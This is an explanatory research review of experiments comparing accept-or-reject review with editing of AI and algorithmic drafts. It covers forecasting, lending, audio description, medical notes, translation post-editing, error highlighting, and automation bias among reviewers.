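Before seeing any of the model's forecasts, participants chose whether to rely on the model or on themselves for all 20 students. The researchers randomly varied how far people who chose the model could change its forecasts. The first experiment had 288 participants in a laboratory, and the second had 816 online. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, an earlier working paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, includes another online experiment, in which 1,040 participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers.

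| Forecasting task | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, laboratory | None | 32% |
| Test scores, laboratory | Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% |
| Test scores, laboratory | Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Test scores, online | None | 47% |
| Test scores, online | Up to 10 percentiles each | 71% |
| Test scores, online | Up to 5 percentiles each | 71% |
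| Test scores, online | Up to 2 percentiles each | 68% |
| Airline passengers, online | None | 47% |
| Airline passengers, online | Up to 5 ranks each | 75% |
| Airline passengers, online | Any change to 10 of the 20 | 77% |

People chose the model much more often when they could change its forecasts, but how much they could change them hardly mattered. Most people didn't make the largest change allowed. In the online test-score experiment, those who could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles changed it by 5.0 on average, and those who could change it by up to 2 changed it by 1.3. People also preferred human forecasts they could change. In a further experiment, allowing small changes raised the share choosing another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share choosing the model's from 46% to 69%.

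In both test-score experiments, people who couldn't change the model's forecasts made larger average errors than every group that could. This was because more of them relied on their own forecasts, which were less accurate than the model's. Edits can cancel the benefit of relying on the model. In the airline experiment, participants who could change ten forecasts by any amount chose the model far more often than those who could change none, but their average errors were about the same. They changed those ten forecasts by an average of 4.2 ranks, close to the model's average error of 4.3. People who could change every forecast by up to 5 ranks changed them by an average of 1.8 and did somewhat better.

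These experiments don't compare binary review with editing. One group could only choose whether to use the model, but it made that choice once, for 20 forecasts it hadn't seen. A reviewer reads each output before deciding on it, and can reject a bad letter and still approve the good ones.

### More use of the model, or better edits

To test whether the edits themselves help, researchers have to stop people from choosing whether to use the model. Dietvorst and colleagues did this in the first half of their third test-score experiment, with 818 online participants. They randomly assigned people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, to change each one by up to 10 percentiles, or to change them freely. Free editing led to significantly larger errors than leaving the forecasts unchanged (p = 0.021). Editing within the 10-percentile limit made no detectable difference (p = 0.53).

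Participants then chose a method for a second set of ten forecasts. They could use the model's forecasts unchanged, use their own, or adjust the model's, by up to 10 percentiles for some participants and without limit for others. The average errors were 17.9 percentiles for people who chose limited changes, 18.2 for those who left the model's forecasts unchanged, 20.3 for those who chose unlimited changes and 24.5 for those who used their own forecasts. Because people chose their own method, these differences may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. However, people offered limited changes made smaller errors overall than people offered unlimited changes, even among those who had all used the unchanged model for the first set.

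The choice of forecaster matters much more than the edits, according to a rough calculation that combines the second-round errors with the shares from the earlier online experiment. If 47% of people use the unchanged model and the rest use their own forecasts, the average error is 21.5 percentiles. Raising the share to 71% cuts it to 20.0. Letting that 71% make limited changes cuts it only to 19.8, and even that improvement is doubtful, because the difference between the model's error with edits (17.9) and without them (18.2) could easily be due to chance.

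Editing could add little here because the participants knew nothing that the model didn't and couldn't recognise a bad forecast by looking at it. If a student does unexpectedly badly on the day, a forecast can be far off without containing any mistake that a reviewer could have caught. By contrast, if a letter offers £300 when the guidelines allow £100, a reviewer can catch the mistake by checking the guidelines. The experiments are therefore good evidence about overruling a sound forecast on a hunch, but poor evidence about correcting a draft against a source.

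In the laboratory experiment, a fourth group had to make every forecast themselves but could see the model's forecast. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing it. Dietvorst and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, which helped because the model's forecasts were more accurate than people's. Anchoring would do harm if the figure on the screen were the mistaken £300.

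Editing also affected how people saw the model afterwards. In the third experiment, 30% of those who had been free to change the model's forecasts in the first half chose to use them unchanged in the second half, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use them unchanged in the first. The latter group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had received no feedback on how bad their own forecasts might be, which may explain part of the difference. Greater trust is useful when people would otherwise abandon a good model, but it could increase automation bias in a reviewer whose job is to catch the model's errors.

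Whether limited changes help depends on the same conditions. A limit keeps uninformed people close to a good forecast, but it also prevents large corrections. If the right offer was £100, an employee who could lower a £300 offer by no more than £50 would have to send £250 or reject the letter. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that larger changes may help when forecasters have important information that the model lacks, as studies of workplace forecasting suggest.

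### Lenders who know their customers

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested changes by people who did have such information. The participants were 428 companies that lend to their customers by selling goods on credit. They used Credit2B, a service that scores each customer's credit risk and recommends how much credit to allow. In November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider for adjusting the recommended amount. The slider started at the model's figure, and the instructions were to move it if the lender had private information about the customer.

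The other half could already depart from the recommendation, so they weren't limited to accepting or rejecting it. Before the experiment, the credit lenders gave differed from the recommended amount by 62% on average, although about a quarter of loans hardly differed at all. Many employers restricted departures or required a manager's approval. The slider made them easier by changing the credit report itself, which lenders typically needed to approve a loan. The experiment thus compares editing inside the system with making exceptions outside it.

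Credit2B didn't save the slider positions, so Costello and colleagues inferred the slider's use from the amounts lent. Departures from the recommendation grew 18% more among lenders with the slider than among those without it. Total lending didn't change detectably, which suggests that lenders moved credit from some customers to others. They made many small reductions and fewer large increases.

The changes seem to have helped. Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more for lenders with the slider, and fewer of their loans went to debt collectors. Nearly all of the benefit came from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model had little information. Lenders with the slider did no better than the others on publicly traded companies or on private ones with social media accounts. Lenders were also more likely to have written a comment about a customer when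 they departed further from the model, which is consistent with their using what they knew.

Late payment got worse, however, among customers that many suppliers were competing for. Lenders with the slider may have judged these customers badly, or they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales, since they also saw a 68% larger increase in orders. The order data aren't broken down by customer, so they can't confirm that lenders were trading risk for sales. If they were, changes that look like overcorrection by the model's standard were reasonable given the lenders' goals. A company reviewing AI letters faces a similar problem if its auditors judge edits only by the compensation guidelines while employees are also trying to keep valuable customers.

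Other research on lending supports the idea that people add value when they know something the model doesn't. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined small-business loans for which officers made the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers contributed more to profits when they used more soft information, meaning impressions and knowledge that are hard to express as numbers. They contributed less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment on car loans, compared automated decisions with human ones instead of combining them. The automated decisions produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates, and people did worst on the riskier and more complex loans.

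There is one more reason not to credit the slider with the whole effect. Lenders who received it also got an email, a banner on their home page and an invitation to a webinar, all encouraging them to use their own knowledge. Encouragement might work without any new control. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when he encouraged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically. A cleaner version of the Credit2B experiment would have sent the same message to both groups. It would also have run for longer, since two months is a short time in which to judge credit decisions. (Costello discloses that she sat on Credit2B's advisory board.)

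### The missing comparison

A limited search found no experiment that randomly assigned some reviewers to accept or reject AI outputs and others to accept, reject or edit the same outputs. Recent experiments on human review tend to vary other things. For example, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice from a person and an AI together. Other studies vary the help people see, and two of them are useful for planning the missing experiment.

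In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. With one form of help, 77% adopted the AI's suggestion when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time, so researchers can't assume that rejecting an error corrects it.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of presenting an AI fact-checking assistant. When people saw only the evidence it had gathered, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on items the AI judged correctly and didn't fall on items it got wrong. Some other presentations raised accuracy when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong. If an experiment added an edit box along with a new layout or extra explanations, researchers wouldn't know which change had affected the results. Reviewers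 who can edit and those who can only accept or reject should therefore see the same draft and source documents.

For the compensation letters, researchers could randomly assign employees to four groups. One would accept or reject each draft, and another would accept, reject or edit it. A third would have to correct any draft they didn't accept, as in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. The fourth would write letters without a draft, to show how often employees make the same errors unaided. Each employee should stay in one group, because an hour of editing may change how someone uses a reject button.

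Researchers would also have to decide what happens after a rejection. They could randomize this too, giving some employees a new AI draft and having others write the letter themselves. Some drafts should have no errors, some a single error and some several, because the model of noticed and missed errors predicts that editing does better with single errors and binary review with several. Some errors should be slips that anyone could check against the file, and others should require knowledge of the guidelines. Most drafts should probably be clean, since employees may search harder if they find an error in every other letter.

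Checkers who don't know which group a letter came from would then count the errors in every final letter, noting whether each error was already in the draft or is new. The timing would cover everything until a letter is ready to send.

The trial would need about 30 approved letters per group to have an 80% chance, at the usual 5% significance level, of detecting the difference in the share of letters with errors that the illustrative model predicts when flawed drafts have three errors each. If they have one error each, the predicted difference is much smaller, and the trial would need about 470 letters per group. Both numbers are minimums because letters checked by the same employee tend to have similar results. Each employee should also review more than ten letters, because employees may become less willing to make corrections as they tire. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the ten tables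 they used may have been too few for fatigue to show.

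## Experiments that follow known errors through human review

Until someone runs that trial, the closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers knew about an error in a draft and counted how many people corrected it. A low count could mean that editing hides errors, or that people couldn't have recognised the error under either interface. But if people seldom make the same mistake without a draft, the error was easy to avoid, and the draft is probably why it survived.

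### A missing ingredient and a wrong angle

Audio description is spoken narration that tells blind and partially sighted people what a video shows. Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, asked 30 beginners to describe five videos of about two minutes each. Each participant described one cooking video from scratch and edited AI drafts for the other four. Two of these drafts were weaker because the researchers had only told the model to describe the scene. For the two stronger drafts, they also gave the model professional guidelines, a transcript of the soundtrack and its own descriptions of earlier scenes.

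| | From scratch | Weaker draft | Stronger draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per video, easier videos | 38.4 | 30.0 | 14.0 |
| Average workload from 0 to 100, easier videos | 42.4 | 37.2 | 29.2 |
| Average share of AI content kept, all videos | – | 67% | 93% |
| People who included an ingredient missing from both drafts | 14 of 16 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 8 |
| People who corrected a wrong angle | – | – | 1 of 13 |
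| People who revised a wrong location | – | – | 2 of 15 |

The easier videos were the two cooking videos and an animated film clip, which nobody described from scratch. Even the eight minutes that the weaker drafts saved are uncertain, because the reported p-value of 0.032 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

The share of AI content kept is a poor guide to how much of a draft was right. For each clip of narration, Do and colleagues score how much of the wording, timing and delivery the editor left alone, with wording and timing counting for 45% each. An editor who rewrote every word but changed nothing else would still have kept at least 55% of the AI's content by this measure. Correcting one wrong number hardly changes the score.

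The stronger draft for an origami video told viewers to turn the paper 45 degrees, but the video showed a turn of 90 degrees. The stronger draft for a neuroscience video said a circle was around the centre of a neuron, but it was around the centre of one section. Of the two people who revised this sentence, one only deleted the word "center". Editors also removed 55 clips from the stronger drafts, none of them for being untrue.

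These groups are small, but most editors like these would probably miss both errors. The 95% confidence intervals for the share who catch each error run from 0.2% to 36% for the angle and from 2% to 40% for the location. However, the researchers picked out these cases afterwards, so these cases don't show how often editors miss errors in general. Some of the origami editors did correct a fold that the draft wrongly described as diagonal.

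It is also unclear whether the drafts caused the errors, because nobody described the origami or neuroscience video from scratch. A beginner working alone might also have misjudged the angle or left it out. Editors spent about 14 minutes on a stronger draft whether the video was easy or hard, so they don't seem to have slowed down where errors were more difficult to see.

The missing ingredient was half a teaspoon of baking powder, which the cooking video displayed in large text. It can't have been hard to see, since 14 of the 16 people who worked from scratch included it. Only 1 of the 6 people who edited the weaker draft included it, and the others very likely missed it because of the draft. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The gaps between the stronger draft and no draft (p = 0.29) and between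 the two drafts (p = 0.14) could easily be due to chance. Even the first result deserves some caution, because a researcher who looks through many cases will find a few striking ones by luck.

Do and colleagues suggest that people who have a lot to correct may overlook even obvious gaps. If so, a poor draft does harm both through its own errors and by using up the attention people need to catch others.

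The weaker draft also left out half a tablespoon of oil, which 3 of the 6 editors restored. Only one editor restored the baking powder, so at least two fixed the oil but approved a description that still lacked baking powder. With only accept and reject buttons, they would presumably have rejected the draft. If they had then written their own descriptions as well as the people who worked from scratch did, they would probably have included the baking powder. This is the clearest case in these experiments of editing preserving an error that rejection might have removed. Writing a new description would have taken about 38 minutes, though, and having read the draft might still have affected what they noticed.

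Some editors also introduced problems. One changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup" in a description of a dish served with a red sauce. "Chili sauce" came from the text that accompanied the video on YouTube, which the model had received but the editing screen didn't show. The draft was therefore probably right, and the editor couldn't have known. Another editor added that a woman was hiding but kept the draft's "the woman" instead of naming her as Rapunzel.

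Do and colleagues propose letting people watch the video once before they see the draft. That would help people catch the baking powder, since those who start without a draft usually notice it. It might do little for the angle, which requires a closer look at one moment.

### An invented splint

Physicians in Seoul did much better with an error that contradicted the patient's record. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six emergency physicians write discharge notes for 50 past cases. An hour after finishing, the physicians edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order.

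The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found one that described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the error, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. The physicians had just written their own notes on the patient, which may have helped them notice it. But a physician who had treated the patient would also know that there was no splint, so the result may be realistic for ordinary work. The larger problem is the sample, which has only six physicians and one error.

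Six of the drafts left something out. Song and colleagues looked for the same items in 36 notes that the physicians had written by hand (six omissions times six physicians), and the item was missing from 21 of them, or 58%. The researchers take this as a sign that the missing items weren't critical to safety, which may be true, but people also forget things that matter.

The comparison shows that physicians often omit these items when writing without AI, but not whether the drafts made omissions more likely. The other 15 handwritten notes included the item. If fewer than 15 of the 36 edited notes did, the drafts would have led physicians to leave out things they would otherwise have written, as seems to have happened with the baking powder. Song and colleagues report what happened to the invented procedure in the edited notes, but not what happened to the omissions.

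Three other physicians rated all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been produced. The average scores were:

| | Handwritten notes | Unedited AI drafts | Edited drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the drafts shorter and slightly worse on completeness and correctness, so physicians may have cut some correct material along with the unnecessary text. If the note needed that material, cutting it was overcorrection. But the differences are small, and the raters didn't agree closely about correctness. They also saw each unedited draft six times. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, the drafts no longer scored significantly higher than the edited notes on any measure.

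If physicians could only accept or reject the draft, one who noticed the splint error would have had to write the note themselves. Writing a note took a median of 69.5 seconds, compared with 32 seconds for editing a draft, and the raters liked the notes physicians wrote themselves less. If the splint was the draft's only serious error, editing the draft removed the same error that rejecting it would have. The model of noticed and missed errors also favours editing when a flawed draft has a single error.

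### Pointing out possible errors

If errors survive because people don't notice them, marking the suspicious passages should help even when the editing options stay the same. Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested this with business researchers at Accenture. There were 140 of them, according to Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*. (Chakraborty works for Accenture.)

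MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports the results of an experiment in which each participant had 70 hours to write two summaries of companies, using as much or as little of a ChatGPT text as they liked. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the text. The first had no highlighting. The second marked statements that might be untrue in orange and listed missing information in blue underneath. The third had the same marks and also highlighted terms that were probably right in purple.

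| Highlighting | Omissions detected | Extra time compared with no highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | – |
| Possible errors and omissions | 54% | No significant difference |
| Possible errors, omissions and probably correct text | 48% | 43% on one summary, 61% on the other |

Participants without highlighting also missed 31% more errors in the first summary and 10% more in the second. These percentages are hard to interpret because MIT Sloan Management Review doesn't give the underlying rates. In the first summary, 31% more could mean that people without highlighting missed about 52 errors in 100 rather than 40, or about 13 rather than 10.

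The figures for omissions are more useful. All three groups could edit freely, so the option to edit can't explain why one group detected 17% of omissions and another 54%. People reading the plain text missed 83 of every 100 omissions, and about 37 of those seem to have gone unnoticed because nobody pointed them out. The missing condition about the receipt in the letter to the travel company's customer is an omission too. An employee can see a wrong date, but nothing in the letter marks where the condition should be.

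Participants missed about half of the omissions even with highlighting, which showed the missing information in blue below the text. Some may have decided that it wasn't worth including, and others may have stopped reading at the end of the draft.

A real tool would probably do worse, because the researchers prepared the highlighting partly by hand. Software would miss some errors, and people might then assume that unmarked text was safe (automation bias). The researchers planted some unmarked errors that could have tested for this, but MIT Sloan Management Review doesn't report the results for them separately.

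Participants' final summaries were 60% to 80% identical to the ChatGPT text, which MIT Sloan Management Review takes as evidence of anchoring. Similarity alone is weak evidence, since people also keep text because it is good. Stronger evidence would be that people kept wrong statements they wouldn't have written themselves, but this experiment couldn't show that because every group started from the ChatGPT draft.

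The highlighting didn't make participants feel more aware of which errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Gosline, the MIT researcher who worked on the experiment, interprets this as a sign that people overestimate how well they spot AI errors. Participants may also have reported their awareness accurately, because someone who finds errors by following orange marks hasn't necessarily learned to find them without the marks.

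### Agreement that comes from a shared draft

A company that has two people edit the same output and compares their versions may still miss some of the remaining errors. For example, 12 of the 13 people who edited the origami draft failed to correct the angle. If all 12 left the sentence as it was, any two of their versions would match, which would make the incorrect 45 degrees look right.

Linguists met this problem long before AI chatbots, when they began having people correct machine-made labels instead of labelling text themselves. In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (2010), Fort and Sagot compared marking words as nouns, verbs and so on from scratch with correcting pre-annotations of varying quality. Pre-annotation made the work faster and improved the results, but it also introduced biases. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), Berzak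 and colleagues studied people who corrected a program's analysis of sentence structure, and found clear anchoring on the program's output. The corrected analyses were worse than ones based on human work, and using them as the answer key made the program look more accurate than it was.

For example, suppose a machine labels 1,000 words and gets 100 wrong. Two people each correct a random half of the wrong labels and leave everything else alone, so each ends up with 50 errors. They agree on the 900 labels that were right from the start, about 25 that both corrected, and about 25 that both left wrong. That makes about 950, or 95% agreement.

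Now suppose the same two people label the words from scratch and again make 50 errors each, but in random places. They agree on only about 902 labels, or 90%. Their work is as accurate as before, but they agree less because their errors no longer come from the same source. Comparing the two sets of labels now exposes nearly all of each person's errors, compared with only half under pre-annotation.

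Measuring the machine against either person's corrected labels also overstates its accuracy, giving 95% when the real figure is 90%. A company will overrate its drafting system in the same way if it scores drafts against the letters its employees approved, because every error an employee misses counts as correct.

Removing the edit option wouldn't solve this. Two people who can only accept or reject a label still see the same suggestion, and if both accept a wrong one, they still agree. To find shared errors, some people have to label a sample without seeing the machine's answer first.

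### Telling editors that AI wrote the draft

Telling people that a draft came from an AI might also make them more careful. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects editing. They recruited 300 people with a background in computer science to improve research paper abstracts, half written by the papers' authors and half by GPT-4o. They told only some participants the source of each abstract. Each participant edited three abstracts and could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted one chosen at random.

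| Abstract written by | Author disclosed to editor | Average edit distance in characters | Share accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| People | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

In Hazra and colleagues' experiment, edits to AI abstracts averaged 245 characters when participants didn't know the source and 211 when they did, although the difference could be chance (p = 0.18). They nevertheless conclude that AI abstracts received more extensive edits when the source was disclosed. The reduction in editing was statistically significant only for abstracts written by people (p = 0.045). Participants also accepted AI abstracts more often with disclosure, but the evidence for this is suggestive at best (p = 0.081).

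People who said they would use AI for their own writing edited an abstract more lightly when they knew it came from an AI. Knowing this made little difference among those who wouldn't use AI. A label saying that AI wrote a letter may therefore reduce scrutiny at a company whose employees like the drafting software.

A second paper, *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), examines what kinds of changes the editors made. It groups keystrokes from 869 of the editing sessions into bursts of activity. Among editors with at least a master's degree, disclosing AI authorship cut the share of bursts that restructured the text by 16 percentage points and raised the share that replaced words or phrases in place by 19 points. For abstracts written by people, disclosure had the opposite effect.

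Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to a stigma against AI text, but participants may instead have trusted the AI's structure or thought machine-written text wasn't worth restructuring. Replacing words in place can correct a wrong date but is less likely to reveal that a letter is missing a condition.

They also report that editors improved the weakest passages and made the strongest ones worse, on measures such as how clearly a sentence shows who is doing what. Chance would produce part of this pattern, because a passage with an unusually high score has more room to fall than to rise, so even random changes would tend to lower it. The result therefore isn't good evidence that people damage good writing.

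Neither paper counts factual errors, so neither can show whether disclosure helps people catch them. Their most relevant result for error correction may be about readability. When Hazra and colleagues didn't disclose the author, participants rated the AI abstracts as more readable than the originals (73 against 68 out of 100), and they edited abstracts less when they found them more readable. That is sensible if the aim is to improve the prose, but a readable letter can still contain the wrong amount of money, and an employee who judges it by how well it reads will leave the £300 uncorrected.

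### False alerts and a reject button

People could edit in all of these experiments, but not in a test at Duolingo. The company runs an English exam that people take at home, and universities and visa authorities use the results. Its proctors watch recordings of the exam and decide whether to uphold alerts from cheating-detection software. One program looks for typing patterns that suggest a person is copying a text instead of composing one.

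Lee (2026), in *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, describes how researchers took past exams in which nobody had cheated, attached invented copying alerts to them, and gave them to proctors as ordinary work. The proctors upheld half of the alerts, an undercorrection rate of 50%. They weren't careless people, since they regularly scored above 90% on the company's accuracy checks. (The test didn't affect anyone's exam result.)

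An edit box can't have caused these errors, because the proctors didn't have one. The recordings contained no copying and the real software hadn't flagged them, so the proctors seem unlikely to have seen copying in half of them without an alert. This therefore looks like automation bias under binary review. The errors were awkward to check, though, because a proctor can point to the moment when someone copies from a sheet of paper, but has to watch the whole passage to be fairly sure that nobody did.

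Duolingo then changed its instructions to proctors but kept the software and the screen the same. Under the new guidelines, proctors had to treat an alert as preliminary and find independent evidence in the recording before upholding it. They rejected 71% of invented alerts, up from 50%. If the new guidelines caused the rise, proctors had made many of the earlier mistakes because they hadn't looked for evidence, not because the evidence was too hard to judge. But Duolingo ran the two tests one after the other instead of randomly assigning proctors to the old or new guidelines, so something else may have changed in between.

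Proctors also rejected more genuine alerts under the stricter rule, 13% compared with 9% before the change. If all of those alerts were correct, overcorrection rose by 4 percentage points while undercorrection fell by 21. On those figures, the new rule reduces the total number of wrong decisions only if more than 16% of alerts are false. A company might still prefer it when false alerts are rarer than that, because someone wrongly accused of cheating can lose a university place. If one wrongful accusation is as bad as five missed cheats, the new rule is better once more than about 4% of alerts are false.

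Accept-or-reject and editing interfaces could use the same rule, requiring employees to find the compensation amount in the guidelines before sending a letter. The highlighting experiment and Duolingo's test suggest that what people have to look at affects how many errors they catch, even when their options for responding stay the same.

Lee also describes a weakness of binary review unrelated to attention. Duolingo's software detects headphones, and the original screen asked proctors only whether to flag the session. When the object was a hearing aid, a fair proctor answered no. Anyone using that answer to improve the software would conclude that it had made a detection error, although it had correctly found something that looked like a headphone. Lee's solution is to ask two yes-or-no questions, one about whether the detection was right and one about whether it was a violation.

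## Measurements of reviewer time and effort

A proctor takes longer to answer two questions about an alert than one. Similarly, an employee takes longer to correct a letter than to reject it, at least when counting only the time until they submit their decision. Whether the quicker decision saves work overall depends on how much work remains afterward.

### What each interface leaves the reviewer to do

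The interface affects every part of reviewing a draft letter, which can involve reading it, checking its statements against the file and guidelines, deciding what to do, correcting errors and rechecking the result.

| Part of the work | Binary review | Edit-and-approve review |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Every draft, including replacements, but the reviewer can stop at the first serious error | Each draft once, to the end |
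| Checking | Enough to find one reason to reject | Every statement, including what the right version would be |
| Deciding | Once per draft | Once per doubtful passage |
| Correcting | None, but the model or another writer has to replace the whole output | The reviewer changes the faulty passages |
| Rechecking | A full check of the replacement | Mainly the changed passages |

Suppose an employee takes 4 minutes to read, check and decide on each drafted letter, and notices an error in 3 drafts out of 10. If correcting and rechecking a flawed draft takes another 2 minutes, editing takes an average of 4.6 minutes per letter (4 + 0.3 × 2). If the employee instead rejects flawed drafts and spends 20 minutes writing each replacement, the average is 10 minutes (4 + 0.3 × 20). If the model writes the replacements and they are no better than the first drafts, the average is 5.7 minutes (4 / 0.7).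 If timing stopped at the first decision, accept-or-reject review would appear to take 4 minutes and look faster than editing.

If the employee stops reading a draft on finding an error, and finds it halfway through on average, each rejected draft takes only 2 minutes. The total for binary review, including new drafts, then falls from 5.7 to 4.9 minutes per letter. Editing is still slightly faster at 4.6 minutes, but a small change in any of these assumed times could make binary review faster.

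### Time, edits and thought

Researchers have studied the editing of AI outputs longest in translation, where *post-editing* means correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of effort: temporal (the total time a person takes), technical (the number of edits) and cognitive (the thinking needed to find and correct the errors). Researchers can't record thinking directly, so they estimate it from pauses between keystrokes, eye movements, or what translators say when asked to think aloud.

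One common measure of technical effort is HTER, the human-targeted translation edit rate, which Snover and colleagues introduced in 2006. The plain translation edit rate counts the edits needed to match a reference translation, as *CHORUS* (2026), a study of AI tools for translators, explains. For HTER, the reference is a corrected version of the same machine translation:

HTER = edits / words in the corrected version

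Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, and so does moving a group of words together.

*The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (Green, Heer and Manning, 2013) includes an English sentence about schizophrenia that begins "The latter may range from loss of train of thought". Google Translate produced "Celui-ci peut aller de la perte d'un train de la pensée", where "train" means a railway train. A translator changed this to "Ceux-ci peuvent aller de la perte du fil de la pensée". The translator replaced four words, and the corrected version has eleven, so HTER is 4/11, or 36%.

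The four edits count equally, although they weren't equally important or easy. Replacing "train" removes nonsense that any French reader would notice. Changing "celui-ci" to "ceux-ci" makes "the latter" plural, and the translator had to remember the previous English sentence to know this was right. As with any edit rate, a low HTER may mean only that the translator missed errors.

### Translating with and without a machine draft

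By 2013, companies had tried post-editing for decades with mixed results. Green and colleagues cite a test at the software company Adobe in which post-editing cut translation time by 22% to 51%, and one at the language technology company Tilde in which translators worked faster but made more errors. In a study from around 1990, post-editing on paper took 7% less time than translating from scratch, but post-editing on a screen took 20% more.

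Green and colleagues ran a more careful experiment with 48 professional translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German. Each translator worked on 27 sentences from English Wikipedia articles, translating some from scratch and post-editing the others. The researchers randomly assigned sentences to the two methods so that easier sentences wouldn't favour one of them. For post-editing, the text box already contained a machine translation, which translators could keep, change or delete.

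Post-editing was faster on average in all three languages, although Green and colleagues list six German translators who were faster on average without the machine's help. Online workers who compared the translations in pairs, without being told to count errors, also judged the post-edited ones better. The evidence for better quality was strong for Arabic and French (p < 0.001) but weaker for German (p < 0.05).

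In the recordings of keyboard and mouse activity, translators working from scratch typically paused to read, typed for a while, and then paused again to revise. Post-editors typed less and paused less often, but their pauses were longer and took up more of the total time. This suggests that the draft saved more typing than thinking, although a long pause might also have been a break from the work.

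The experiment didn't include accept-or-reject review, but its results allow a guess about it. A translator who can only accept or reject a wrong draft has to read it and then translate the sentence from scratch. That takes longer than translating from scratch without a draft, which was already slower than post-editing. Accept-or-reject review could have saved time only if many of the sentences had needed no changes, which is less likely with the machine translation of 2012 than with today's.

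### Missed errors and needless changes

Fast editing is of little use if errors remain, so newer studies also examine the corrected text. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professionals post-edit translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. Another 18 professionals helped prepare the highlights or judged the results. The researchers added 13 serious errors to the translations, for example by inverting numbers or negating statements. Some translators saw plain text, and others saw highlights on words that might be wrong.

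Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the planted errors than those without them, but they weren't consistently faster. Editing time depended more on who did the editing than on the highlights. A statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing time when it included the identities of the translator and the passage, but only 41% without them. Slower translators didn't improve the text more than faster ones, so a company can't assume that an employee who takes longer over each letter is more careful.

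The highlights also affected how much text translators changed. Italian translators edited 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them, while Dutch translators edited 14% without them and 9% to 11% with them. Overall quality scores differed much less than editing rates, so some of the additional Italian edits were probably unnecessary. But each version had only three translators per language, so their individual habits could explain much of the difference.

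Vadehra and colleagues measured more directly how a machine's first pass affects editing time. Eight professional editors corrected three versions of 5,789 English sentences, the original and the output of each of two grammar programs. A different editor handled each version of a sentence. The programs reduced the average time per sentence from about 31 seconds to about 27.

Starting from a program's output may also have helped editors miss fewer errors. In one of the two sets of sentences, the final versions contained 66% of the corrections in the answer key when editors started from the original, and about 71% when they started from a program's output. In the other set, the share was about 60% to 61% either way.

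The editors were told to edit as little as possible, but only about half of their changes matched the answer key. The other half were not necessarily needless, because most sentences have more than one good correction. In one of the sets, the two people who wrote the answer key matched it nearly 99% of the time, while other human correctors matched it 45% to 56% of the time. A company that counted every difference from an approved answer as overcorrection would blame its employees for many harmless edits.

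Neither study used the latest AI models. Sarti and colleagues used NLLB, an open translation model, and Vadehra and colleagues used grammar programs from 2019 and 2020. Better drafts should reduce the time people spend on corrections, but reviewers who don't know which drafts are right still have to check them all. Judging the final text is also slow. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), a study of translated scientific abstracts, marked the errors in only about twenty of several hundred texts. The time this takes may be one reason so many companies measure edits instead.

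### Why a one-word edit can take more judgement than a rewritten paragraph

If an employee changes £300 to £100 in a 200-word compensation letter, the HTER is 1/200, or 0.5%. The edit takes a second, but finding the right amount could easily take several minutes, because the employee might have to open the guidelines, work out which rule applies to a cancelled trip and check what the customer paid.

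If the employee replaces all 40 words of the opening paragraph because it sounds cold, HTER is 20%. This may take only a minute, since the employee doesn't have to look anything up and many different openings would do. The second edit involves 40 times as much technical effort as the first, but it takes less time and probably less thought.

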